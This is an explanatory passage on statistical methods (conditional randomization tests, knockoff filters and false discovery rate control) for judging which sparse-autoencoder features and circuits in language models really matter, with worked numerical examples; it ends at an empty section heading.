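# Conditional randomization tests and knockoff filters for attributing model behaviour to features and circuits

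## What feature and circuit attributions are, and what controlling their errors means

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through the parts inside it. Many of its findings are attributions, which are claims that some part of a network matters for some behaviour. An attribution can be wrong, and a search through tens of thousands of parts has many opportunities to produce a wrong one by chance. Statisticians faced this problem long ago in medicine and genetics, and they have methods that limit how often a search reports effects that don't exist. Researchers disagree about whether those methods suit the insides of neural networks.

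### Activations, features and circuits

A language model predicts the next word of a text through a long series of arithmetic steps. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads that move information from one position in the text to another. Attention heads and single neurons are examples of components, which are any internal parts of a network that a researcher can measure or replace.

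In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit. The logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's, which is positive when the model scores the correct name higher. Over 100,000 such prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

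Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a task.

Heads and neurons make awkward units for such explanations, because a single one often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of many simpler pieces. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition of an activation vector x as

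x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a fixed direction that the SAE has learned, and each f is a number giving how strongly that direction is present on the current input. Most of the f's are zero on a given input. The term b is the same for all inputs, and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Each coordinate f is an SAE feature, and ideally it is active on something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns. Marks and colleagues gave each SAE 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses an SAE with 32,768 features, taken from a single layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

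### How an ablation becomes an importance score

To find out whether a component matters, researchers usually ablate it. They run the model on the Mary-and-John prompt and record the logit difference. Then they run it again, replacing one component's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and letting the rest of the network recompute. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the effect on that prompt is −2. The average effect over many prompts is the component's importance score. This takes too long for thousands of SAE features, so Marks and colleagues estimate all the effects together from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes, and keep the components whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, a threshold of 0.1 left a circuit of 86 nodes.

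That threshold is a minimum effect size, and we can't tell from it how many of the 86 nodes would fall below it on new prompts. A network run twice on the same prompt with the same replacement values gives the same answer, but an attribution can still be wrong by chance. It normally concerns a whole class of prompts, of which the researcher has tried a few hundred, and the replacement values are often drawn at random too.

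### Tests, and what goes wrong with many of them

A statistical test assesses the evidence against a null hypothesis, which here is some version of "this component does not matter". Suppose a researcher has 200 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and finds that an SAE feature is on average 0.4 units more active on the positive ones. She shuffles the labels at random 999 times and recomputes the gap after each shuffle. In 19 of the shuffles, the gap is at least as large as the real one. She counts the real data as one more arrangement, so her p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02.

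Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A very small p-value may mean only that one of the other assumptions is false, which matters a good deal for methods that rely on a model of the activations.

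Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, or false positive. A researcher who rejects whenever p is at most 0.05 accepts a 5% chance of this error in each test where the null hypothesis holds. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. Both matter, because a test that never rejects makes no Type I errors but also detects no effects.

If none of Pythia-70M's 32,768 features had anything to do with sentiment, testing each at 0.05 would still give about 1,638 false positives (32,768 × 0.05). If 100 of the features do matter and the tests have 80% power, the researcher would find about 80 real features and 1,633 irrelevant ones, so about 95% of her list would be wrong. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers 3.9 million features in six models. If all of those were irrelevant, the same cut-off would give about 195,000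 false positives.

This happens with real activations. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with randomly set weights. Across 300 film-review sentences, several summaries of its activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing.

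The oldest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 32,768 features it becomes about 0.0000015. This caps the probability of any false positive at 5%, but real effects have to be very strong to be detected. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a less strict target in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. If a search reports R discoveries and V of them are false, the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/R, with the ratio set to zero when there are no discoveries. Someone screening for candidates to study further can usually tolerate one false discovery in ten.

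Their procedure for keeping the FDR at or below a level q works as follows. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the k-th smallest with kq/m. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that line, and reject the null hypotheses for that p-value and all smaller ones. Their own example is a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients, with 15 comparisons and q = 0.05:

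| Rank k | p-value | Line (0.05k/15) | p ≤ 0.05, no correction | Bonferroni (p ≤ 0.0033) | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | reject | reject | reject |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | reject | reject | reject |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | reject | reject | reject |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 | reject | – | reject |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | reject | – | – |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 | reject | – | – |
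| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 | reject | – | – |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 | reject | – | – |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 | reject | – | – |
| 10 | 0.3240 | 0.0333 | – | – | – |

The other five p-values range from 0.4262 to 1 and meet none of the significance thresholds. The fourth row is the comparison of deaths, so whether the trial supports a claim about mortality depends on the choice of correction.

The sloping line is based on a rough upper estimate of the share of rejections that are false. With a cut-off of t, at most about m × t true null hypotheses will be rejected, and dividing that by the total number of rejections gives the estimate. At the fourth p-value, it is 15 × 0.0095/4, or 3.6%. At the ninth, it is 7.7%, which is too high.

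Controlling the FDR limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions of a study, and the share in any single list may be much higher. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers who control the FDR at 10% can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". This is wrong because the actual share in that list is unknown. The 1995 proof also assumes independent test statistics, but features from one SAE are often correlated.

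### Correlated causes, and three kinds of claim

Correlated features raise a further problem, which epidemiologists call confounding. In *Coffee Consumption and Lung Cancer Risk*, Narita, Saito and colleagues (2018) followed about 87,000 Japanese adults for an average of 17 years. Men who drank five or more cups of coffee a day developed lung cancer at 1.88 times the rate of men who drank none. But 76.9% of the heavy coffee drinkers smoked, compared with 43.4% of those who drank none. After the researchers adjusted for smoking, the ratio fell to 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), so the data no longer provided much evidence that coffee raised the risk.

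Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if learning X doesn't help predict Y once Z is known, that is, if P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z). If coffee is related to lung cancer only through its link with smoking, then coffee and lung cancer are associated but conditionally independent given smoking. Adjusting for Z works only as well as Z is measured. The ratio for coffee and small cell carcinoma, one type of lung tumour, was still 3.52 after full adjustment, and Narita and colleagues suspect that their smoking data were incomplete. An SAE feature can likewise predict the answer only because it tends to fire alongside another feature that carries the information.

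"This component matters" can mean several things. A component is associated with the label if its activation varies with the true answer in the dataset, whether or not the network uses it. It is associated with the output if its activation varies with the network's output. Intervening on it has an effect if replacing its activation changes the output.

A feature can be reliably associated with a model's failures even when removing it does not fix them. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts, counted an answer as right only if the model produced the correct name, and tested which of 24,576 SAE features behaved differently when it failed. After a strict correction for multiple testing, 146 features remained. The strongest was about 56 times more active on failures than on successes. It responded to the word "keys",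 and the model got 42 of the 45 prompts about keys wrong. Yet setting this one feature to zero at one layer did not undo the failures. Accuracy on those 45 prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reduces the problem to a network with two activations that are always equal, where the output depends only on the second. The first activation predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not affect the output.

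### Three positions

Enkhbayar favours testing SAE features by conditional resampling. This means comparing each feature with synthetic values that mimic its relation to the other features but carry no extra information about the label, then reporting the features that stand out at a stated FDR. The conditional randomization test and the knockoff filter both work this way. Another position is to keep ablation as researchers practise it, because replacing a component and watching the output directly measures an effect inside the network. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, keeps the ablations and applies error control to the effects they produce, which left six of 89 candidate features on the IOI task.

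The disagreement is partly about whether the null hypothesis should be that a feature has no association with the behaviour given the other features, or that replacing the feature has no effect. It is also about assumptions, because conditional resampling needs a good model of how activations vary together, whereas ablation needs a replacement value that the rest of the network can process normally. Fitting such a model for thousands of features may take more compute than running the ablations. All three positions also have difficulty moving from single components to circuits. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads, "backup" heads that normally do little took over the copying, so testing one head at a time can miss duplicated parts of a mechanism.

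## How the conditional randomization test and the knockoff filter work

The usual way to adjust for a confounder such as smoking is to fit a regression model, which assumes a particular form for how the response depends on the explanatory variables. That assumption is hard to justify when the response is a sentiment label and the explanatory variables are thousands of SAE features. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) assume full knowledge of how the explanatory variables vary together, but nothing about how the response depends on them. Both the conditional randomization test and the knockoff filter rely on this model-X assumption. It is easiest to justify when unlabelled data are plentiful, because you can learn how the variables vary together without observing the response.

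The data consist of a response Y and explanatory variables X₁, …, Xₚ. In a search over SAE features, each row of data is one prompt, Xⱼ is the activation of feature j on that prompt, and Y is the label or the output. The null hypothesis for feature j is that Y and Xⱼ are conditionally independent given all the other features.

### The conditional randomization test

The conditional randomization test (CRT) takes one feature at a time.

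1. Choose a statistic T that measures how strongly feature j is related to Y, and compute it on the real data.
2. On every row, replace the value of feature j with a random draw from its distribution given the other features on that row. The draw must not use Y, and the other columns stay as they are.
3. Recompute T on the altered data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K copies, and set p = (1 + number of copies whose T is at least as large as the real one)/(K + 1).

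This example again uses 200 film reviews, half of them positive. An imaginary SAE has one feature for praise and another for exclamation marks, each either on or off to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Reviews | Positive reviews | Exclamation feature on | On and positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise feature on | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Praise feature off | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 |

Of the 80 reviews with the exclamation feature on, 65% are positive, compared with 40% of the rest. A test that shuffles the labels gives a p-value below 0.001. But among reviews with praise, 80% are positive whether or not the exclamation feature is on, and among reviews without praise, 20% are positive either way. The exclamation feature therefore doesn't help predict whether a review is positive once we know whether it contains praise.

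For the CRT, let T be the number of positive reviews with the exclamation feature on, which is 52 in the real data. The feature is on with probability 0.6 when there is praise and 0.2 when there isn't, and the copies are drawn at random with the same probabilities. T therefore averages 80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2 = 52 across copies, the same as its real value. If T is 52 or more in 10 of 19 copies, then p = 11/20 = 0.55, and the researcher has no reason to reject the null hypothesis.

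Suppose T had been 66. The copies have a standard deviation of about 4.7, so 66 is almost three standard deviations above their average, and probably none of the 19 would reach it. The p-value would then be 1/20 = 0.05, the smallest possible with 19 copies. With 999 copies, about two would reach 66, for a p-value of about 0.003.

This p-value is valid because, if the null hypothesis is true, Y carries no information about Xⱼ beyond what the other features carry. The real column is then a draw from the distribution of Xⱼ given the other features, just like the K copies. The K + 1 columns are therefore exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so the real T is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 values. With 99 copies, p is at most 0.05 only if the real T is among the five largest of 100, which happens 5% of the time, or less often if there are ties.

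This argument holds for any statistic T, whether a regression coefficient or the accuracy of a large neural network. A terrible choice of T reduces power but does not change the false positive rate. The likelihood ratio would be the most powerful statistic, but Shaer and Romano (2022) point out in *Learning to Increase the Power of Conditional Randomization Tests* that computing it requires the true distribution of Y given the features, which is unknown.

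The conditional draws matter. Many importance measures instead shuffle a feature's column, which breaks its link with the other features as well as with Y. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, tried shuffling on simulated data with 500 features, only 40 of which affected the response, and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. The FDR was nearly 80%, against a target of 10%.

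Conditioning can also reveal features that a test of simple association would miss. In an example from Candès and colleagues, two fair coins are flipped, and Y is 1 if exactly one lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with Y, but given one coin, the other determines Y.

The main drawback of the CRT is the number of copies it requires. To report 129 of 32,768 features at an FDR of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs p-values of at most 0.1 × 129/32,768, or about 0.0004. Each of those features then needs at least 2,540 copies, and if T comes from a fitted model, the researcher must refit the model for every copy.

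These p-values are also not independent, although the Benjamini-Hochberg proof assumes they are. Liu, Katsevich and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation*, consider the procedure very robust to this dependence in practice. A version with a full guarantee exists, but it divides q by roughly 0.58 plus the natural logarithm of the number of tests, which is about 11 for 32,768 features.

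### Knockoffs and the two conditions they must meet

The knockoff filter tests all the features together, usually with a single model fit. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, devised it for linear regression with more observations than variables, and Candès and colleagues extended it to any number of variables and any kind of response. The researcher makes one synthetic copy of each feature, its knockoff, and lets the real features compete with their knockoffs. Writing X̃ⱼ for the knockoff of Xⱼ, there are two conditions:

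- Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged. With three features, for example, (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃) must have the same distribution as (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃).
- Given the real features, the knockoffs are independent of Y. This holds automatically if the researcher makes them without looking at Y.

The swap condition implies that feature 2 and its knockoff have the same correlation with feature 1. If feature 2 predicts sentiment only because it tends to fire alongside feature 1, its knockoff will predict sentiment equally well, and either one will be equally likely to get the higher importance score.

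Using shuffled rows of the whole data matrix as knockoffs takes less computation than constructing proper ones. Shuffling keeps the correlations among the copies but destroys those between the copies and the originals. Barber and Candès simulated 100 variables with correlations of 0.3, of which 30 affected the response, and set a target FDR of 20%. The actual FDR was 45.61% with shuffled copies and 12.29% with proper knockoffs.

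When the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, there is an explicit recipe. Suppose that each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and that Σ is their covariance matrix. Choose non-negative numbers s₁, …, sₚ and let D be the diagonal matrix with these numbers on its diagonal. For a row of features X, written as a column vector, draw the knockoffs from a normal distribution with

mean X − DΣ⁻¹X and covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D.

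The features and knockoffs then have the joint covariance matrix

| | X | X̃ |
|---|---|---|
| X | Σ | Σ − D |
| X̃ | Σ − D | Σ |

Swapping a feature with its knockoff does not change this covariance matrix. A normal distribution depends only on its mean and covariance, so the swap condition holds.

The correlation between a feature and its knockoff is 1 − sⱼ. Large values of sⱼ are better, because a feature can't score clearly higher than a knockoff that is almost identical to it. But such knockoffs exist only if the matrix 2Σ − D has no negative eigenvalues, which limits how large sⱼ can be when features are strongly correlated.

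For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the largest value they can share is s = 0.2. The recipe then gives

X̃₁ = −0.053X₁ + 0.947X₂ + e
X̃₂ = 0.947X₁ − 0.053X₂ + e,

where e is the same random noise in both lines, with variance 0.189. The knockoff of X₁ is mostly X₂ plus noise. It has a correlation of 0.9 with X₂, as it must, and 0.8 with X₁. If the two features had a correlation of 0.99, each would have a correlation of 0.98 with its own knockoff, and the filter would need a great deal of data to tell them apart.

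This gets worse with many variables. Candès and colleagues warn that giving every feature the same s leads to very low power, because the most strongly correlated group of features limits s for all of them. Choosing each sⱼ separately is better but requires solving a large optimization problem, which they make feasible by splitting the features into blocks.

For other distributions, Candès and colleagues prove that you can construct exact knockoffs by drawing them one at a time, each from the distribution of Xⱼ given all the other features and the knockoffs drawn so far. Computing that distribution at each step can be very hard, so in practice they used knockoffs that match only the means and covariances. These are exact for normal variables and approximate for anything else, including SAE features, which are zero on most inputs.

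### Why the signs of irrelevant features are fair coin flips

With the knockoffs in hand, the researcher computes a statistic Wⱼ for each feature. A common choice starts from the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Fit it to all 2p columns, real and knockoff, and let

Wⱼ = |coefficient of Xⱼ| − |coefficient of X̃ⱼ|.

A large positive Wⱼ is evidence that feature j matters. Any other statistic works if swapping Xⱼ with X̃ⱼ reverses the sign of Wⱼ and leaves every other W unchanged.

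If the null hypothesis is true for a feature Xⱼ, swapping it with its knockoff X̃ⱼ doesn't change the distribution of the full data set, including Y. This is because the swap condition keeps the joint distribution of features and knockoffs the same, and neither Xⱼ nor X̃ⱼ provides any information about Y once the other features are known. But the swap reverses the sign of Wⱼ, so Wⱼ must be equally likely to be positive or negative. The same reasoning applies to any group of null features swapped together, so their signs behave as independent fair coin flips, even when the size of every W is known.

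Suppose the filter selects every feature with Wⱼ ≥ t. Some of those features are null, but we can't tell which. A null feature's statistic is as likely to be at or below −t as at or above t, so the number of statistics at or below −t estimates the number of false discoveries. If anything, this estimate is too high, because a few relevant features may also have statistics at or below −t.

### The knockoff+ threshold

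The version with an exact guarantee, called knockoff+, uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of Wⱼ at or below −t)/(number of Wⱼ at or above t) ≤ q.

Suppose the nonzero statistics, in order of absolute value, are 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 7.0, 6.2, 5.5, −4.9, 4.1, 3.8, 3.0, 2.7 and −2.2, and the target is q = 0.2.

| t | At or above t | At or below −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
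| 5.5 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 4.1 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 3.0 | 9 | 1 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| 2.7 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| 2.2 | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

The smallest t that meets the target is 2.7, so the filter selects ten features. As t decreased, the ratio rose above 0.2 and then fell back within the target, which is why the rule uses the smallest acceptable t instead of stopping at the first failure.

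The proof depends on the extra 1 in the numerator. Let V⁺ be the number of null features at or above the threshold and V⁻ the number at or below its negative. The rule ensures that the share of false discoveries is at most q × V⁺/(1 + V⁻), so the FDR is at most q as long as the ratio V⁺/(1 + V⁻) averages no more than 1. With two null features and a threshold of zero, the coins give V⁺ = 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the ratio is 0, 1/2 or 2 and averages 0.75. With more null features, the average approaches 1 but stays below it. Barber and Candès show that raising the threshold from zero until the estimate first meets the target can't push this average above 1. Without the extra 1, the ratio would be infinite whenever every coin came up positive.

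They also define a plain knockoff filter, which drops the 1 from the threshold rule. It controls a slightly weaker quantity than the FDR, which adds 1/q to the number of discoveries before dividing. The difference is small for long lists of discoveries but can matter for short ones. In a simulation with strongly correlated variables, where the filter typically made fewer than five discoveries, its actual FDR was 26.67% against a target of 20%.

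Enkhbayar's list has 129 features at q = 0.1. For knockoff+ to return a list that long at the same q, one plus the number of statistics at or below −t can be at most 0.1 × 129 = 12.9, so at most 11 statistics can lie there. With 11, the ratio is 12/129, or 9.3%. A twelfth would raise it to 10.1%, and the filter would have to choose a different threshold.

The same rule sets a minimum length for the list. The numerator is at least 1, so the filter selects either at least 1/q features or none. The minimum is 5 features at q = 0.2, 10 at q = 0.1 and 20 at q = 0.05.

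This minimum list size is awkward for behaviours that depend on only a few components. If only eight features are relevant, any list of 20 or more is at least 60% false. To keep the FDR at 5%, the filter must then return nothing at least 11 times out of 12, however strong the eight effects are. The CRT with Benjamini-Hochberg can report a single feature, provided there are enough copies to produce a very small p-value.

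The filter can do well when enough variables are relevant. Barber and Candès simulated 3,000 observations of 1,000 variables, of which 30 mattered, with a target FDR of 20%. Knockoff+ found 61.5% of the relevant variables, compared with 48.9% for Benjamini-Hochberg applied to ordinary regression coefficients. Candès and colleagues reanalysed genetic data on Crohn's disease and made twice as many discoveries as the original study.

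### Faster versions of the test

Tansey and colleagues' holdout randomization test (HRT) avoids refitting the model for each copy of the data. It splits the data in two, fits a predictive model on one part, and measures the model's error on the other. It then makes K copies of the held-out part, replaces feature j in each with conditional draws, and measures the same model's error on each copy, which requires only a round of predictions. To get the p-value, it counts the copies whose error is no higher than the error on the real data, adds one, and divides the total by K + 1. The HRT is a special case of the CRT and has the same guarantee.

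However, only the held-out data count towards the test, and Liu and colleagues found that this substantially reduces power. Tansey and colleagues address this with cross-validation, fitting several models so that every row is held out once. On their simulated data, the cross-validated test with a lasso model found about 45% of the relevant features, against 15% for lasso knockoffs. They have no proof that the cross-validated version is valid, although its p-values appeared valid in their simulations.

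The choice of model also affects power. Random forests had low power, possibly because their predictions often stay the same when a feature changes slightly, and the test counts ties against rejection.

Liu and colleagues' distilled CRT uses all the data and keeps the guarantee. For each feature j, it fits one model that predicts Y from the other features and keeps the residuals, the part of Y the model doesn't explain. It also subtracts from Xⱼ its expected value given the other features, which leaves a second set of residuals. The statistic multiplies the two residuals in each row, sums the products over all rows, and takes the absolute value. Because the model of Y doesn't use Xⱼ, it is fitted only once for the real column and all its copies, and each copy then needs only a simple sum.

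If Xⱼ given the other features is normal with standard deviation σ, the p-value can be computed without the copies. Under the null hypothesis, the sum before taking its absolute value is normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared Y residuals. If that standard deviation is 12 and the statistic is 30, the statistic is 2.5 standard deviations from zero and p is about 0.012.

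Screening reduces computation further. The researcher runs a quick lasso on all the features and sets p = 1 for those it drops. This can only raise p-values, so it can't create false positives.

The simplest distilled test handles interactions poorly, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Liu and colleagues offer a variant that keeps the few other features most strongly related to Y and lets Xⱼ interact with them. But Zhong, Kuffner and Lahiri (2021), in *Conditional Randomization Rank Test*, report that distilled tests have less power when the response depends on the features in complicated ways. Their test puts the real column and about 100 copies into a single model and ranks them by importance. It is valid as long as the model treats all those columns alike. With 100 copies, no p-value can fall below 1/101, which is too coarse when correcting for multiple tests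 across thousands of features.

### Versions based on e-values

All these tests fix the sample size in advance. A sequential version lets the researcher check the evidence after every prompt and stop at any time. It uses an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

A sequential version of the conditional randomization test can be built as a series of bets. The researcher starts with 1 unit. For each new prompt, she draws one conditional copy of feature j and compares how well a predictive model does with the real value and with the copy. She multiplies her total by 1.5 if the model does better with the real value and by 0.5 if it does better with the copy. A tie leaves the total unchanged. Under the null hypothesis, the real value and the copy are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to give the better result and the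 total doesn't grow on average. The probability that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so she can reject at the 5% level as soon as it does. Eight wins in a row would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. Between prompts, she can also retrain the predictive model on the data already used. Khera's anytime-valid tests apply the same idea to ablation effects.

E-values also help with a weakness of knockoffs, which is that they are random. Two researchers with the same data, features and settings can get different lists because they drew different knockoffs. Derandomized knockoffs combine many runs. In each run, a selected feature receives the score

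p/(1 + number of Wⱼ at or below −t),

where p is now the number of features, and an unselected feature receives 0. The average of V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is at most 1, so the scores of all the null features together have an expected total of at most p. That remains true after averaging each feature's score over the runs. The final list consists of the k features with the highest average scores, for the largest k at which all of them are at least p/(qk). Each false discovery on a list of length k then adds 1/k to the false share and needs a score of at least p/(qk). The false share is therefore never more than q/p times the null features' total score, and its expected value is at most q.

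With 32,768 features and 11 statistics at or below −t, each feature selected in a run scores 32,768/12, or 2,731. For a final list of 129 features at q = 0.1, each feature's score must average at least 2,540 across runs, so it must be selected in about 93% of them. Setting a stricter target of 0.05 within each run lowers that percentage. A run that selects 129 features can then have at most five statistics at or below −t. With five, each selected feature scores 5,461, and being selected in 47% of runs is enough. However, each run may select fewer features under the stricter target.

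### What the methods assume and guarantee

The CRT and the knockoff filter assume the following:

- The rows are independent draws from one distribution. Prompts sampled separately from a large collection satisfy this, but neighbouring words from one text generally don't.
- For the CRT, the researcher knows the distribution of each tested feature given the others. For knockoffs, she needs the joint distribution of all the features. With an estimate in its place, the FDR can exceed q by an amount that Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, bound in terms of the estimation error.
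- The copies or knockoffs don't depend on Y, except through the features themselves.
- The CRT applies the same statistic to the real column and every copy. The knockoff statistic changes sign when a feature and its knockoff trade places.
- The researcher doesn't choose among several random runs after seeing the results. Drawing knockoffs ten times and reporting the longest list breaks the guarantee.

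If these hold, the guarantees apply at any sample size, with any number of features and any relation between the features and Y:

- For each null feature, the CRT produces p ≤ α with probability at most α.
- Knockoff+ has an FDR of at most q.

The FDR is only an average, so a filter that returned nothing nine times out of ten and an entirely false list the tenth time would have an FDR of 10%. The FDR also doesn't give the probability that any one selected feature is a false discovery, and the last feature to pass the threshold is usually more doubtful than the first.

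The guarantees also cover only the features that a method selects. A relevant feature can go unselected because there is too little data, its knockoff resembles it too closely, or fewer than 1/q features stood out. A relevant feature can also be null by definition. Candès and colleagues describe a case in which X₁ and X₂ are independent, X₃ is exactly X₁ − X₂, and Y depends on X₁ + X₂. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so none adds information once the others are known. All three null hypotheses are therefore true, and a perfect test would select nothing, even though Y depends on X₁ and X₂.

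## The case for testing features by conditional resampling

Suppose a researcher sets the exclamation-mark feature to zero on a film review full of praise. The exclamation-mark and praise features often fire together, so the later layers now receive a combination of activations that was rare in training. If the output changes, that rare combination may be the cause, and the exclamation marks may not matter. Conditional resampling would instead give the feature a value it could plausibly have had on that review, given the other activations.

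Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) make the same argument about a model's inputs in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*. Networks often respond strangely to inputs unlike their training data, so importance scores measured on such inputs can mislead. They also describe how correlated features can cause harm, using the example of an oncologist whose software recommends treatments from the gene activity in a tumour and lists the genes behind each recommendation. Gene activity is highly correlated, and a method that ignores this may list well-known cancer genes that the model doesn't use, which would lead the oncologist to trust the recommendation for the wrong reason.

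A search that reports the largest effects also tends to overestimate them, because some variables rank high partly by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A procedure that controls the false discovery rate (FDR) accounts for the size of the search and gives readers an error rate for the list.

Neural networks also suit the model-X assumption better than most subjects do, because an interpretability researcher can get more unlabelled data by running the model on another million sentences, whereas a geneticist has to recruit more people.

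### Testing the inputs behind one prediction

Burns and colleagues test which parts of a single input matter to a fixed model. The model's output is a deterministic function of the input, so they replace conditional independence with a different null hypothesis. If a word in a review is unimportant, the model's output on the real review should look like a typical output when that word is replaced by a draw from Q. Q is a distribution of uninformative values that fit the rest of the review.

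The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) applies the steps of the CRT to one input, using the model's output as the statistic. To test a word, it replaces the word K times, reruns the model each time, and computes a p-value from the rank of the original output among the new outputs. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then selects which words to report.

For large models, thousands of reruns per word take too much compute. The One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT) needs only one replacement for each word. It subtracts the output after the replacement from the original output and applies the knockoff+ threshold to these differences.

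In their simulations, each feature had a 30% chance of coming from an "interesting" distribution centred on 4. Otherwise it came from a background distribution, which also served as Q. One model had 100 features in 50 pairs and added a weight for each pair in which both values were at least 3 in size. The other was a neural network that had learned to add up the absolute values of 25 features. With a target FDR of 20%, the one-sided tests gave these results:

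| Features | Model | IRT: FDR | IRT: power | OSFT: FDR | OSFT: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Pairs | 0.2% | 39.3% | 0.6% | 83.6% |
| Independent | Neural network | 13.9% | 97.9% | 21.2% | 96.2% |
| Correlated | Pairs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Correlated | Neural network | 12.9% | 71.6% | 14.2% | 61.1% |

The FDR stayed below the target or very close to it, and in most settings both tests had more power than established attribution methods at the same FDR. Both had low power in the pairs model with correlated features. For the IRT, this may be partly due to using 100 draws, which made its smallest possible p-value 1/101. With that minimum, 100 features and a 20% target, Benjamini-Hochberg must reject at least five features or none.

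These FDRs come from simulations. The theorem behind the OSFT applies only when the differences for different features are independent, which in practice means the features themselves must be independent. With proper knockoffs, the swap condition makes the signs independent. The OSFT replaces each feature separately, so the differences for correlated features can rise and fall together, and the number of large negative differences is then a poor estimate of the number of false discoveries.

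For a collection of independent inputs with at most N tested parts each, Burns and colleagues prove a looser bound of N times the target. This bound is uninformative for their own applications. They tested 95,518 words in 1,000 film reviews at a target of 15%. The average review had about 96 words, so the bound exceeds 1,400%. They also tested 222 hand-picked patches in 50 photographs at a target of 20%. At least one photograph must have had five or more patches, so the bound is at least 100%.

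The photographs do show why realistic replacements are attractive. One contains two impala. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around one input, highlighted the animal on the left, while the OSFT highlighted the one on the right. An inpainting model then replaced each animal in turn with plausible background, producing two altered photographs that anyone can inspect. The probability of "impala" fell sharply only when the animal on the right was removed.

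In another photograph, the classifier's probability for an airship fell from 97.0% to 5.2% after the inpainting model painted the airship out. But the OSFT also selected a patch of empty sky, because the inpainting model had filled it with something unrealistic and the probability fell to 81.1%. The selections were also somewhat unstable. When Burns and colleagues shifted the automatically chosen boxes by one pixel in each direction, the lists of selected boxes had an average overlap of 75%.

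On the film reviews, the OSFT selected about 4% of the words, including "terrible", "disappointed" and "pleased". These are sensible choices, but on real text the test depends on Q, the distribution of replacement words, being realistic but still different from the distribution of the words that matter. The replacements came from a second language model, which had learned to predict a hidden word from the rest of the review. If that model were perfect, every real word would be a typical draw from Q, and the null hypothesis, as Burns and colleagues define it, would be true of every word, even "terrible". Their simulations avoid this problem because Q produces only background values.

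### What a Shapley value implies about a p-value

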